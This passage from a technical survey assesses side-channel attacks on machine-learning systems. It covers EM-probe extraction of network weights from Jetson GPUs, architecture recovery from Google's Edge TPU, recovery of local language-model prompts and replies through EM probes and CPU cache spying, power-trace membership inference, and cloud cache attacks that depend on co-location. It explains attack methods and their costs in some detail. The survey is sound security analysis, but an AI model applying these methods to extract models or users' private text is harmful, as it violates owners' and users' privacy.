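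The attacker must choose the inputs because the GPU processes four weights at once. One instruction multiplies four pairs of INT8 numbers and adds all four products to the running sum. Testing every combination of four weights would take 2³², or about 4.3 billion, guesses. An attacker who sets three of the four inputs to zero has only one weight to find, with 256 possible values. This is easy in the first layer, which receives the attacker's inputs directly. In deeper layers, the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, so the attacker must find images that produce zeros in the right places. Horvath and colleagues suggest ways to do this but leave open whether these methods would work in practice.

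| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | FP16 | INT8 |
| Collecting traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Most traces needed for a weight | 20 million | 3 million |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The times are for a network that processes one image at a time. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images together, collection and alignment took five days, and the number of traces needed rose from an average of 300,000 to 500,000. Processing images together therefore gave little protection on a small GPU, because it can run only a limited number of threads at once.

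Analysis took longer than measurement. Recovering all 9,564 parameters at six minutes each would take one computer about 40 days. Horvath and colleagues judged that extracting a complete model was beyond their computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. They have not shown this, and extracting the deeper INT8 layers would require solving the problem of choosing inputs as well as using more computers.

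NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. This advice is reasonable for a company that keeps its Jetson boards in a locked factory, but it doesn't help one that sells cameras with the boards inside, because the likely attacker is a customer who has physical access to the board.

### Kraken: Tensor Cores at close range

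BarraCUDA attacked a GPU's general-purpose units. Larger neural networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath and colleagues, March 2026) recovered weights from these units for the first time. It used the Jetson Orin Nano again, but ran the GPU at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz, which leaves less time to observe each operation. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer (32 filters of 3×3) of a two-layer image-recognition network with INT8 weights.

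They made the attack more efficient by predicting the leakage of many threads together. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. BarraCUDA predicted the leakage of a single thread and treated everything else as noise. On a Tensor Core, however, the same weight meets 16 different inputs at once, and the resulting 16 sums overwrite 16 old ones. The new model adds the Hamming distances of all these updates:

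P = HD(old sum 1, new sum 1) + … + HD(old sum 16, new sum 16)

Activity that a single-thread model would dismiss as noise thus becomes part of the signal.

A filter applies the same weights to every part of an image, so a single trace contains several moments at which the chip multiplies the same weight by different inputs. Horvath and colleagues improved the attack further by combining the leakage from two or three of these moments, adding the samples and squaring the sum. For one weight, combining three moments ranked the correct value first after just over 10,000 traces.

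The size of the improvement over BarraCUDA is hard to state precisely. *Kraken* gives its average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with the "millions" that BarraCUDA needed. Those millions match BarraCUDA's maximum figures, but its average for INT8 weights was also about 300,000, so the average fell by a factor of three at most. However, the newer attack targeted hardware with a faster clock and units that do more work in parallel.

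The attack still relied on chosen inputs, with three of every four set to zero. The researchers expect that recovering all four weights together, without choosing inputs, would take more traces. The bare chip also let them photograph the GPU's processing blocks in infrared light before placing the probe. Every active block leaked weights, but some blocks leaked only some of them.

### Kraken at a distance: detecting leakage without recovering a model

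The distant measurements in *Kraken* targeted Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta, running on the RTX 4090. They relied on the signal from the card's clock because the calculations slightly change that signal's strength, much as speech changes the strength of an AM radio broadcast.

Horvath and colleagues obtained several results at a distance, with very different levels of evidence. The model's overall activity was the easiest to see. Each generated token (a word or word fragment) showed up as a separate burst, so they could count the tokens in short replies. The count gives the length of a reply but no information about the weights.

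They then tested for weight leakage. With the antenna 25 cm away and no glass in between, they recorded 300,000 traces, some with one weight held fixed and others with that weight set to random values. The two groups differed measurably, which shows that the signal depends on the weight. But only someone who already controls the weights can run this test, and a positive result doesn't identify an unknown value. The experiment also had the model process 128 copies of the same input at once, which few services would do and which could strengthen the signal.

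*Kraken* came closest to recovering weights at a distance in a search for an eighth weight at 100 cm, with the other seven assumed known. In the two matrices where the correct value did not rank first, it ranked fifth and twelfth. An attacker who had to keep the top twelve candidates for each weight would face 12⁸, or about 430 million, combinations for a group of eight. Results at 25 cm were better with half as many traces, so distance and glass clearly weaken the attack. *Kraken* supports including weight recovery in a threat model as a demonstrated risk when an attacker can open a Jetson, but only as detectable leakage when the attacker is a metre from a graphics card.

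### Finding the architecture first

The distant attacker in *Kraken* is supposed to identify the model's architecture before extracting its weights, but the experiments, like BarraCUDA's, start from a known architecture. Kurian and colleagues show how an attacker might obtain the architecture from a commercial chip, Google's Edge TPU, which runs neural networks on small devices and whose internal design Google has not published. They recovered each layer's hyperparameters, such as its type, filter size and number of filters, but no weights.

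In this method, the attacker runs the unknown network once and records an EM trace. On the same hardware, the attacker then runs a series of test networks, each with a different guess for the first layer, and correlates their traces with the recorded one. The best match identifies the layer and shows where it ends. The attacker then fixes that layer and repeats the process for the next.

Working one layer at a time keeps the number of guesses manageable. Kurian and colleagues considered 5,528 possible configurations for each layer. A layer's trace depends on the layers before it, since they determine the size of its input. An attacker who trained a classifier in advance would therefore need to cover about 30 million combinations for two layers. Building the comparisons during the attack avoids this but takes about three hours per layer. A 28-layer network would take three and a half days,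 and the largest network they tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

Across 18 networks designed for the Edge TPU, researchers correctly identified an average of 99.91% of the hyperparameters. The errors were small; in one network, they mistook a layer with 965 nodes for one with 963. But the accuracy figure doesn't fully reflect the difficulty of locating connections that skip over layers, which many modern networks have. The traces don't always show where these connections begin. For layers that join two sets of outputs end to end, the researchers found no way to identify the sources and assumed that the attacker would guess correctly.

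The attacker must also load networks onto the device, which is easy on a development board but may be impossible on a finished product that accepts only the manufacturer's software. An attacker with a separate development board could build the comparisons there, though the two devices may differ slightly. Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heatsink, so the attack also involves opening the case. They reported the vulnerability to Google.

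On reconfigurable chips (FPGAs), an attacker may need to learn how the hardware is configured as well as the network's architecture. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to recover this configuration for accelerators built with FINN, a tool that turns neural networks into FPGA designs. These attacks don't yet steal a complete model, since the Edge TPU attack recovers only the architecture and the Jetson attacks assume the attacker already knows it.

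### How the effort grows with the size of the model

Correlation analysis recovers weights one at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of weights. Horváth and colleagues criticise earlier papers for demonstrating an attack on a single 3×3 filter and assuming that it would extend to networks with millions of weights. BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight gives a rough estimate of how long attacks on such networks would take. In the table, a worker is one computer running the analysis at that rate.

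| Target | Weights | One worker | 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters recovered from the Jetson Nano | 9,564 | 40 days | 1 hour |
| Small adapter for Llama 3.2 1B | 524,288 | 6 years | 2.2 days |
| All of EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 60 years | 22 days |
| A model with a billion weights | 1 billion | 11,400 years | 11.4 years |

The last row is consistent with Rakin's claim that no existing side channel scales to recovering billions of weights. The EfficientNet-B0 row is less reassuring, because a company or government could rent 1,000 machines for three weeks.

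These figures are only illustrative, because the rate comes from small, early layers and the calculation treats the load as perfectly shared among workers. Horvath and colleagues describe the analysis as highly parallelisable, and workers can divide up the candidates and the traces, but they cannot start on a layer until they know the weights of the layers before it. Storing 20 million traces of the first FP16 layer alone would also take 8 terabytes at one byte per sample. However, the attacker may need only longer traces for deeper layers, not more of them, since each run of the network passes through every layer. Better leakage models could also reduce the work, as *Kraken* reduced the number of traces.

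The adapter in the table shows how few of a fine-tuned model's weights may be secret. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, each with a 2,048 × 2,048 query matrix, W, that helps the model relate words to one another. Low-rank adaptation leaves this public matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the model adds to W. At rank 8, A has 8 × 2,048 weights and B has 2,048 × 8, for a total of 32,768. The 16 pairs contain 524,288 weights, about 0.05% of the roughly one billion in the full model.

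This count applies if the device runs the adapter unmerged, computing its contribution separately from W. Many developers merge the adapter into W beforehand to save time. The device then holds 67 million altered query weights, and A and B never appear in the calculation. Merging provides less protection than the larger number suggests, because in exact arithmetic, eight suitable rows and eight suitable columns of the alterations to each matrix are enough to work out the rest. Rounding makes this harder, since many of the alterations are small compared with the weights they modify.

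A more serious obstacle is that the six-minute rate may not apply to language models. BarraCUDA's FP16 attack involved about 35,000 candidate values for each weight. On the RTX 4090, each stored result for Llama depends on eight weights, and Horvath and colleagues calculate that isolating one of them could require up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, about 500 million times as many. At BarraCUDA's rate, that many guesses would take one worker more than 5,000 years per weight. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can hold the other seven products constant, which ordinary prompts don't allow. The alternative is to attack the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, but this requires knowing their exact order of calculation, which Horvath and colleagues had not determined. The adapter's small size makes it an attractive target, but nobody has yet demonstrated the attack on a language model.

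## Edge devices: recovering the prompts and outputs of local models

People often run a language model on their own device so that nobody else can see what they ask it. The weights of such models are usually public, so the text is the main secret. An attacker with an EM probe and an attacker with a program on the device can both recover text, but they exploit different steps in the way a model writes:

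1. The program looks up the latest token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The model's layers turn those numbers into a hidden state, a list of numbers that reflects all the text so far.
3. The output projection multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
4. The program picks a high-scoring token, looks up its spelling to display it, and returns to step 1 with the new token.

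The probe attack targets the multiplication in step 3. Cache attacks target the lookups in steps 1 and 4.

### Reading words with a probe

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* demonstrates the probe attack on Llama 3.2 1B running on a Raspberry Pi 5. The output projection computes z = Wh, where h is the hidden state (2,048 numbers), W is a public matrix with 128,256 rows, and z is the list of scores. W never changes, so differences between runs of this step come from h. The step involves about 263 million multiplications and took 22.5 milliseconds in the experiment, so the probe gets a long recording of work on a single secret. To locate the leak, the researchers hid parts of each recording from their classifier. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they hid certain parts of the middle third, where the processor does the multiplications, and barely changed when they hid the beginning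 or end.

They recorded 120,750 traces, 2,415 for each of 50 health and privacy keywords such as "cancer" and "depression". Each prompt told the model to say "hello" and then the keyword. They converted each trace into a spectrogram, a picture of the signal's strength at each frequency over time, and retrained an image-recognition network to name the keyword. The network was right 97.2% of the time, against 2% for guessing. Networks that received the raw signal scored between 5% and 7%, even with more than a billion weights. A defender who tests only the raw signal could wrongly conclude that a device is safe.

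The attacker's main effort is collecting labelled traces on a reference device. The table gives the accuracy for different numbers of training traces. The last column is for an attack that estimates the hidden state and can identify any token in the vocabulary.

| Training traces per word | Choosing among 50 keywords | Choosing among all 128,256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0% |
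| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

The keyword classifier must assign one of its 50 labels to every token, so if a 200-token reply contains two keywords, it mislabels the other 198 tokens. The attacker can discard many of these errors because the classifier was less confident about common and random English words, but it remained confident about medical words it was not trained on. It is therefore better at revealing that someone is discussing an illness than at transcribing what they say.

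### From a hidden state to words and prompts

To go beyond a fixed list of keywords, the researchers trained a network to estimate h from the trace. They then multiplied the estimate by W, as the model does, and ranked all tokens by score.

A toy example with only two numbers in the hidden state shows how an attacker with a poor estimate can recover the wrong word but still learn the subject. Suppose the rows of W are (0.9, 0.1) for "clinic", (0.8, 0.2) for "doctor" and (−0.5, 0.7) for "banana". If the true hidden state is (1, 0.1), "clinic" scores highest with 0.91, followed by "doctor" with 0.82 and "banana" with −0.43. If the attacker's estimate is (0.7, 0.8), "doctor" scores slightly higher than "clinic", 0.72 to 0.71, and "banana" is still last.

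The 94.3% accuracy in the last row of the table is less impressive than the vocabulary size suggests, because the network had learned to produce hidden states for only 50 words. A better test used 25 words left out of training. At first, the correct word had a median rank of 1,327. Hidden states share a large component, and subtracting their average improved the median rank to 443. Training the network to rank the correct token above the rest of the vocabulary improved it to 54.

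With this final version, the correct word was among the first 100 candidates in 67.0% of traces but among the first five in 0.0%, so for a word outside the training set, the attacker gets a long list of candidates. A language model might pick a sensible sentence from a series of these lists, but the experiments did not include running text.

The hidden state h also carries information about the prompt, because the model computes it from all earlier tokens. To recover the prompt, the researchers trained a second language model to turn hidden states back into text. Training required no measurements because Llama's weights are public, so they could run about 2.5 million prompts through a copy of the model and save the hidden states.

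In a test, this model reconstructed prompts using hidden states estimated from 1,024 traces. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original prompts (a score of 1 means that two texts have the same representation in a model that compares meanings), and 88.7% contained the right keyword. The reconstruction of one prompt about "coping" was an instruction to write "hello coping" once with no extra words. Another reconstruction replaced "sadness" with "sleep".

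These results provide little evidence about ordinary prompts. Every test prompt was an instruction to repeat two words, so the keyword was also the next word of the reply, and the rest of the instruction never changed. The training set excluded the wording used in the test but included 136,000 prompts built from generic templates, which may have made such instructions easier to guess. It remains untested whether one hidden state preserves enough detail to reconstruct a long, private question.

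### Reading text with a program on the same device

An attacker whose program runs beside the model does not need to measure any arithmetic. The embedding table is a plain list, so the address of a token's row is

address = start of the table + token number × size of one row

If each row of the embedding table takes 4,096 bytes, the row for token 500 begins 2,048,000 bytes into the table and the row for token 501 begins 4,096 bytes later. An attacker can tell which row the model has just used because that row is in the cache and is faster to read. The program also looks up each token it generates in the table, so replies leak as well as prompts.

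In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a spy program that needs no special privileges, never contacts the model and needs no training data from the victim's machine. The attack works only if the lookup runs on the main processor (CPU), which they say is the default in popular software even when a GPU does the rest of the work. The spy program must also share the table's physical memory with the model. This happens automatically if the spy program can open the same model file, because the operating system keeps a single copy in memory for all programs that read it.

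The spy misses some lookups, and other activity on the machine produces false ones. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to correct the recovered replies, using the fact that a model generates tokens at regular intervals. Prompts are harder to recover because the local model looks up all their tokens at nearly the same time, so the spy recovers the words but not their order. A second fine-tuned model puts the words in order, using the recovered reply as context.

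On a desktop PC, the attack recovered replies with 94.8% character similarity to the originals and prompts with 82.7%. Cosine similarity was about 98% for both. Long prompts were recovered much less accurately than short ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, character similarity was 89.5% for prompts averaging 19 tokens but only 33.2% for prompts averaging 180. Gao and colleagues still counted every one of those long prompts as a success because its cosine similarity was above 0.77, the level at which most people in a survey judged that the recovered text revealed private content. An attacker may therefore learn what a long prompt is about without learning who did what to whom. The correction models were trained on other examples from the same datasets used in the test, so they may do worse on unusual text.

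In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) used the same leak but recovered less. Their program checks rows one after another, and the model's heavy use of memory can push a row out of the cache before the program returns to it, so watching more tokens covers more of the vocabulary but misses more lookups. They found the best balance at about 200 tokens, out of up to 128,000 in a typical vocabulary, and recovered as much as 40% of English text in one pass. Gao and colleagues watched the whole vocabulary by dividing it among several threads, and relied on the language model to fill the gaps.

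Random secrets were easier to recover than prose. An API key, the password that a program uses to access an online service, contains only digits, a few letters and hyphens, so relatively few tokens can appear in it. Adiletta and Sunar recovered 80% to 90% of a key in one pass. Part of a key is useless by itself, and they calculated that the 250 most likely tokens include every piece of a key only 1.4% of the time. The 1,250 most likely tokens include every piece 83.4% of the time, but recovering the whole key would also require the attacker's program to catch every lookup. That is unlikely when it monitors so many tokens, since monitoring 200 worked best. The attacker may get more chances, because a model will often print the key again when it revises code.

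The two papers explain the leak differently. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that it depends on NVIDIA software that keeps CPU and GPU copies of the table consistent. A simpler explanation is that the lookup runs on the CPU by default, which would also expose machines without an NVIDIA GPU.

*Detokenization Leaks* criticises both attacks for depending on particular configurations, and instead targets the conversion of tokens back into text, which every chat program must do. The attacker doesn't need to share the model's data, because operating systems normally let programs share the code of common software libraries. The attacker uses the cache to see when the model calls the conversion code, then checks which parts of the processor core's own small cache the conversion has disturbed. Many tokens disturb the same parts, so the attacker again needs a language model to work out the text from context.

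Instead of the earlier requirements, this attack needs the spy to run on the same physical core as the victim, which is possible when the processor runs two threads on each core. The spy must also send its own prompts to the model to learn which patterns belong to which tokens. This is often easy because Ollama, a popular program for running local models, accepts prompts from any program on the machine by default. The researchers tested the attack on a laptop and a desktop, and recovered outputs from OpenClaw, an AI agent that can handle a user's files and messages.

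For someone who uses a local model on a PC, the malicious program is a more serious threat than the probe. It has recovered whole replies in ordinary English without equipment or access to the room, while the probe has identified single words on a bare circuit board. A threat model for a phone or PC that runs untrusted programs should therefore include a microarchitectural attacker as well as a physical one. The evidence is weaker for phones, because all three cache attacks ran on PCs. Phones usually stop one app from opening another's files, and few phone processors run two threads per core, so these attacks may not work on phones without changes.

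### Recognising an input without reconstructing it

An attacker can violate someone's privacy without recovering any text or pixels. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical record, from which an attacker may only want to learn whether the patient has a certain disease. The paper's attack, ScaAR, predicts the category of an input, such as "dog", from an EM trace. The attacker needs a reference device but doesn't need to know the network's weights or how the hardware works.

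Liu and colleagues recorded one trace for each of 10,000 images, then trained ScaAR on 90% of the traces and tested it on the rest. On an FPGA board running ResNet18, an image-recognition network, ScaAR identified handwritten digits 92.8% of the time and the subjects of colour photographs 89.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A simpler network leaked less, and ScaAR identified digits 45.6% of the time. In a pilot on a Raspberry Pi 5 running a small language model, longer replies produced visibly longer traces, and a leakage test distinguished two tokens.

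On a Raspberry Pi 3, ScaAR identified the subjects of photographs 96.3% of the time, although Liu and colleagues list an accuracy of 72.4% for that type of network on the photographs themselves. Early layers could leak details that the network later fails to use, but a gap this large could also come from the measurement. If someone records all the dogs and then all the cats, a classifier can learn to tell them apart by how much the equipment has warmed up. In a control experiment, ScaAR failed on an untrained network, which suggests that the method in general does not simply detect the images entering the chip or the order of recording. However, that control used a different network.

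*Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, extends EM attacks on inputs to Google's Edge TPU. Earlier work had already recovered network architectures from this commercial chip's traces.

### Finding out whose data trained a model

Physical leakage can also affect people who have never used the device. In membership inference, an attacker who has a record, such as a patient's scan, tries to determine whether it was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on patients with one disease, a match reveals the diagnosis. The usual methods examine the model's outputs, because models tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples they were trained on, but many embedded devices never display those outputs.

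*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) uses power traces instead. The attacker has physical access to the device, can feed it the record, and knows the network's architecture and the record's correct label. The attacker first trains four "shadow" models on similar data, so it knows which records each was trained on. It then runs these models on a reference device, labels the resulting traces "member" or "non-member", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The strongest signal came near the end of the calculation, where the chip compares the final scores and picks the highest.

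The experiments covered two microcontrollers, two kinds of network and four image datasets. The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The power attack's best AUC was 0.907, close to the 0.945 of an attack that uses all the model's output probabilities. In 11 of 16 combinations, the power attack beat one that uses only the predicted label.

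The attack achieved its best result on a network that had largely memorised its training data, classifying 93.9% of its training images correctly but only 19.0% of new ones. Developers would be unlikely to sell a network this inaccurate. When Sanjaya and Mishra considered only images that this network classified correctly, the AUC fell to 0.685. On handwritten digits, increasing the training set from 200 to 5,000 images reduced the AUC from 0.794 to 0.568 on one of the chips. With at most 1% of non-members wrongly flagged, the attack found only 19.7% of members for the memorising network and 1.4% for a network trained on 2,000 digits. A developer can estimate the risk by running an ordinary membership test in software, since models that resisted that test generally resisted the power attack too.

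### Discounting laboratory conditions

The physical attacks on text, inputs and training data all relied on help that a real attacker might lack. The table shows which laboratory conditions each paper relaxed.

| Laboratory condition | *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* | Liu and colleagues (2025) | Sanjaya and Mishra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or reduced clock speed | Kept: 1,500 MHz | Kept on the Raspberry Pis: 600 MHz (Pi 3) and 300 MHz (Pi 5) | No reduction reported |
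| Electrical trigger to align traces | Kept | Relaxed on the FPGA, kept on the Raspberry Pis | Relaxed: a pattern in the trace marks the end of each run |
| Fixed prompt template | Kept for the attacks; 17 templates compared in a separate check | Kept in the language-model pilot; images varied | Does not apply to images |
| Known word position | Kept | Kept in the language-model pilot | Does not apply to images |
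| Same unit for profiling and attack | Kept | Kept, but one test set up the probe again | Separate unit assumed, but effect of switching not measured |
| Averaging of repeated runs | Not used | Not used | Kept: five runs per input |

Relying on a trigger makes these attacks only slightly less realistic, because the attacks in two of the papers worked without one on some hardware. Averaging is also realistic when the attacker chooses the input and can submit it five times, as in membership inference, but not when the attacker is eavesdropping on a conversation.

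The effect of clock speed is harder to judge. A Raspberry Pi 5 can run at 2,400 MHz and changes speed with its workload, which compresses or stretches the signal. Faster equipment can record the shorter signal, but nobody has measured how changes in speed affect the keyword classifier's accuracy. An assessor should repeat the test with the device's normal power management switched on.

The fixed template is the strongest reason to discount the result. With the same prompt, Llama produces the same hidden state for a keyword every time, so all 2,415 traces of "cancer" record one calculation. The classifier learned to distinguish 50 fixed calculations, but in ordinary text the same word can follow from many different hidden states. To address this, the researchers compared hidden states across 17 templates. The same word in different templates had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with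 0.71 for different words in the same template. This suggests that a classifier could learn to recognise a word in several contexts, but the comparison did not measure the accuracy of an attack on a new template.

An attacker who knows the word's position doesn't have to find the keyword in a longer reply. Without that knowledge, the attacker should still be able to separate the tokens, because each one produces its own burst of activity. But the attacker would then have to classify every token, and words outside the list would again cause false alarms.

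How much using the same unit matters depends on what else changes. When Liu and colleagues took down their measuring equipment and set it up again, accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. In *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) built the same network in four ways on one type of FPGA board. Classifiers identified the input 35% to 40% of the time on the design they had trained on, but only about 10% to 15% of the time on the others, where guessing gives 10%. An attacker's reference device may therefore need the same build of the software or circuit as well as the same chip, and a firmware update could force the attacker to start again.

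The results of the cache attacks need to be discounted differently. Gao and colleagues used no trigger, fixed template or known word position, and their program needs no profiling of the victim. In some tests, Adiletta and Sunar chose which tokens to watch by looking at the expected reply. They also fixed their program to a core next to the model's. In *Detokenization Leaks*, profiling on the victim's machine is a realistic part of the attack because the spy is already there. With some software, the table moves in memory whenever the model restarts, so the spy has to learn the patterns again.

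## Shared clouds: CPU caches, memory and getting onto the same machine

In the cache attacks on local language models, the attacker's spy program already runs under the same operating system as the victim's program. In a public cloud, the attacker must first achieve co-location, which means getting a program onto the same physical machine as the victim's, out of hundreds or thousands. Even then, the provider keeps the two customers in separate virtual machines or containers, which removes some of the sharing that the attacks on PCs relied on.

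### Two ways to watch a cache

A cache holds data in lines, usually 64 bytes long. Flush+Reload targets one line that the attacker and the victim share. The attacker removes the line from the cache, waits, and then times reading it again. A fast read means the victim used the line in the meantime, which brought it back into the cache.

For Flush+Reload, the attacker needs a timer precise enough to tell a cache read from a memory read, a cache that both programs use, and some memory that both can read, such as a page of a common library's code. In a cloud, the shared memory is the hardest to get. It can come from deduplication, in which the host machine keeps a single copy of identical pages. When Yan and colleagues first posted *Cache Telepathy* in 2018, they wrote that public clouds widely used deduplication, but in the published version they say that most providers turn it off for security.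 *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) therefore rules out Flush+Reload between cloud customers.

In a Prime+Probe attack, the attacker fills part of a cache with data and times how long the data takes to read back. This requires a timer and a shared cache, but no shared memory. Hardware divides a cache into sets, and each memory address can go into only one of them, so the attacker fills one set at a time. A slow read shows that another program has used the set, but not which address it used or whether the program belonged to the victim or another customer.

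To fill a cache set, the attacker needs an eviction set, which is a group of their own addresses that all map to that cache set. Ordinary programs can't see the physical addresses that determine the mapping, so the attacker has to find the group by trial and error. Cloud providers generally stop two customers from using the same processor core at once, so the attacker has to target the last-level cache, which all of a processor's cores share. On the processor that Zhao and colleagues found most often in Google's Cloud Run service, this cache has 57,344 sets. An attacker who doesn't know which sets the victim's secret affects may have to build an eviction set for every one.

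### Cache Telepathy: measuring a layer by counting blocks

*Cache Telepathy* is the founding cache attack on neural networks. It estimates the size of each matrix from the number of blocks that the matrix-multiplication library divides it into. The library works through the blocks in nested loops, one for each dimension of the multiplication. The code that copies blocks and the code that multiplies them are at different addresses, so an attacker can watch those addresses, count the calls to each and work out how many passes each loop made.

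Suppose a loop uses blocks of 512 rows and makes three passes. Two passes cover at most 1,024 rows and three at most 1,536, so the dimension is between 1,025 and 1,536. Timing the passes narrows this range because OpenBLAS, an open-source library that Yan and colleagues attacked, divides the remaining rows equally between the last two passes to avoid a tiny leftover block. If each of those takes 75% as long as a full pass, it handles about 384 rows, and the dimension is about 512 + 2 × 384 = 1,280.

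This calculation fails when the dimension is less than twice the block size, because no pass handles a full block. The attacker then gets only a range, but can often use the rules of network design to narrow it to one value. In ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, Yan and colleagues measured 3,072 values in each channel of one layer's output, and between 524 and 1,536 in the next layer's input. Designers shrink an image by the same whole number in height and width, so the ratio between the two sizes must be a perfect square. Dividing 3,072 by 4 gives 768, and no other perfect square gives a result within the range. The true figure was 784, but the estimate was close enough to show that the network halves the image's height and width at that point.

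With such reasoning, Yan and colleagues cut the candidate architectures for VGG-16, another image-recognition network, from over 10³⁵ to 16. The starting number depends heavily on how one counts. The larger count is for an attacker who already knows the number and types of layers, and it allows each convolutional layer 32 possible filter counts and 11 filter sizes, or 352 combinations. The published version of the paper counts only the five layers that differ from one another, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, candidates. Both versions end with 16, which is the number that matters to a defender because an attacker can train all 16 networks and keep the best.

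The table shows how many candidates remained under each attack. The costs are based on Yan and colleagues' assumption of two days of GPU time per network at $3 an hour. MKL is Intel's mathematics library.

| Attack and library | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Flush+Reload on OpenBLAS | 16 ($2,300) | 512 ($74,000) |
| Flush+Reload on MKL | 64 ($9,200) | 6,144 ($885,000) |
| Prime+Probe on OpenBLAS | 16 ($2,300) | 512 ($74,000) |
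| Prime+Probe on MKL | 1,936 ($279,000) | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ (unaffordable) |

If a cloud has turned off deduplication, only the Prime+Probe rows apply to attacks between its customers. The victim's choice of library then matters a lot, because MKL handles small matrices in a single loop that Prime+Probe could not follow.

Yan and colleagues also didn't test their attack under real cloud conditions. They ran the attacker and the victim under one operating system on a four-core desktop workstation, without other customers' activity to interfere with the measurements. They also assumed square filters, as the architecture attacks with EM probes did. A 2×4 filter produces the same matrix size as a 1×8 one, so a network with non-square filters would leave more candidate architectures.

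*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a simpler attack, DeepRecon, which uses Flush+Reload to see which functions of a machine-learning framework the victim calls, without sending the model any queries. The paper reports reconstructing entire architectures, but Yan and colleagues object that DeepRecon finds only the number and types of layers, not details such as filter sizes. Those details would matter for a company's own design. They may matter little for well-known designs like the VGG and ResNet networks in the paper's tests, since the sequence of layers can be enough to look up the rest.

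### Why the weights stay hidden

None of this reveals the weights, because their values don't affect which addresses a dense layer reads. Yan and colleagues' *Cache Telepathy* leaves the weights to a separate attack, although Mohammadi and colleagues credit it with recovering a network's parameters as well as its architecture. In the separate attack, the attacker sends the model many inputs, trains each candidate architecture on its outputs, and stops when a copy is accurate enough. The attacker therefore needs access to the model's API as well as a program on the same machine.

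DeepSteal, which Rakin and colleagues published in 2022, is the main attempt to read weight bits through memory. It uses Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which rapidly reading one row can flip bits in the rows beside it. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the values stored next to it, so an attacker whose data sits beside the victim's can infer some of the victim's bits by watching for flips in their own data.

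Some bits are much more useful than others. If a weight is an 8-bit integer, its top bit gives the sign, and the top two bits narrow 256 possible values to 64. DeepSteal uses the leaked bits to limit the range of each weight while training a substitute network. To train it, the attacker must know the architecture and have part of the original training data.

These assumptions make DeepSteal's attacker much stronger than *Cache Telepathy*'s. The attacker must be on the victim's machine and also have data sitting next to the victim's weights in a memory chip that is vulnerable to Rowhammer. A company that trained its model on public images should assume that an attacker can get similar data. A hospital that trained on its own patients' scans is better protected, as long as the scans stay secret.

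The victim's weights must also be in main memory while the attack runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that servers for large language models copy the weights to GPU memory at start-up and use them from there, so attacks on CPU caches and main memory miss most of the computation. Yan and colleagues chose CPUs because companies such as Facebook and Amazon were using them widely for inference. These attacks still matter for smaller models that run on CPUs, and for steps such as token lookup that can stay on the CPU when a GPU does the rest.

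### Getting onto the same machine

*Cache Telepathy* assumes co-location, as do most papers on cloud side channels. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) divide a cloud attack into four steps. The attacker learns how the provider assigns programs to machines, launches programs accordingly, checks whether any are on the same machine as the victim, and then extracts the secret. They note that researchers usually study the last step and neglect the others.

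A simple formula gives a first estimate of the odds. Suppose a data centre has N machines (hosts), the victim's service runs on m of them, and the attacker has programs on k. If placement is random, each of the victim's hosts has a chance of 1 − k/N of being free of the attacker, so the chance of at least one meeting is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

With N = 1,000, k = 200 and m = 5, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The chance would be 20% if the victim used only one host, and almost 99% with 20 hosts. A service that spreads over more machines as it grows therefore becomes easier to find.

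Every copy of a service runs the same network, so an attacker who wants the architecture needs to share a host with only one copy. An attacker who wants a particular user's data must be on the host that handles that user's request, so the relevant number is the fraction of the victim's copies that share a host with the attacker. With random placement, that fraction would be about k/N, or 20% in this example.

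Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, measured co-location on Google's Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in containers, starts more copies when demand rises, and chooses which machines run them. The researchers set up one attacker account and two victim accounts and tested them in three US data centres. They identified each machine by estimating when it had last started, since few machines start at exactly the same time.

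Cloud Run tended to reuse the same hosts for each account. When one account launched 800 copies of a service, Cloud Run put them on just 75 hosts, and later launches used nearly the same ones. Other accounts usually got different hosts, so an attacker could launch thousands of copies on their own usual hosts without ever sharing one with the victim.

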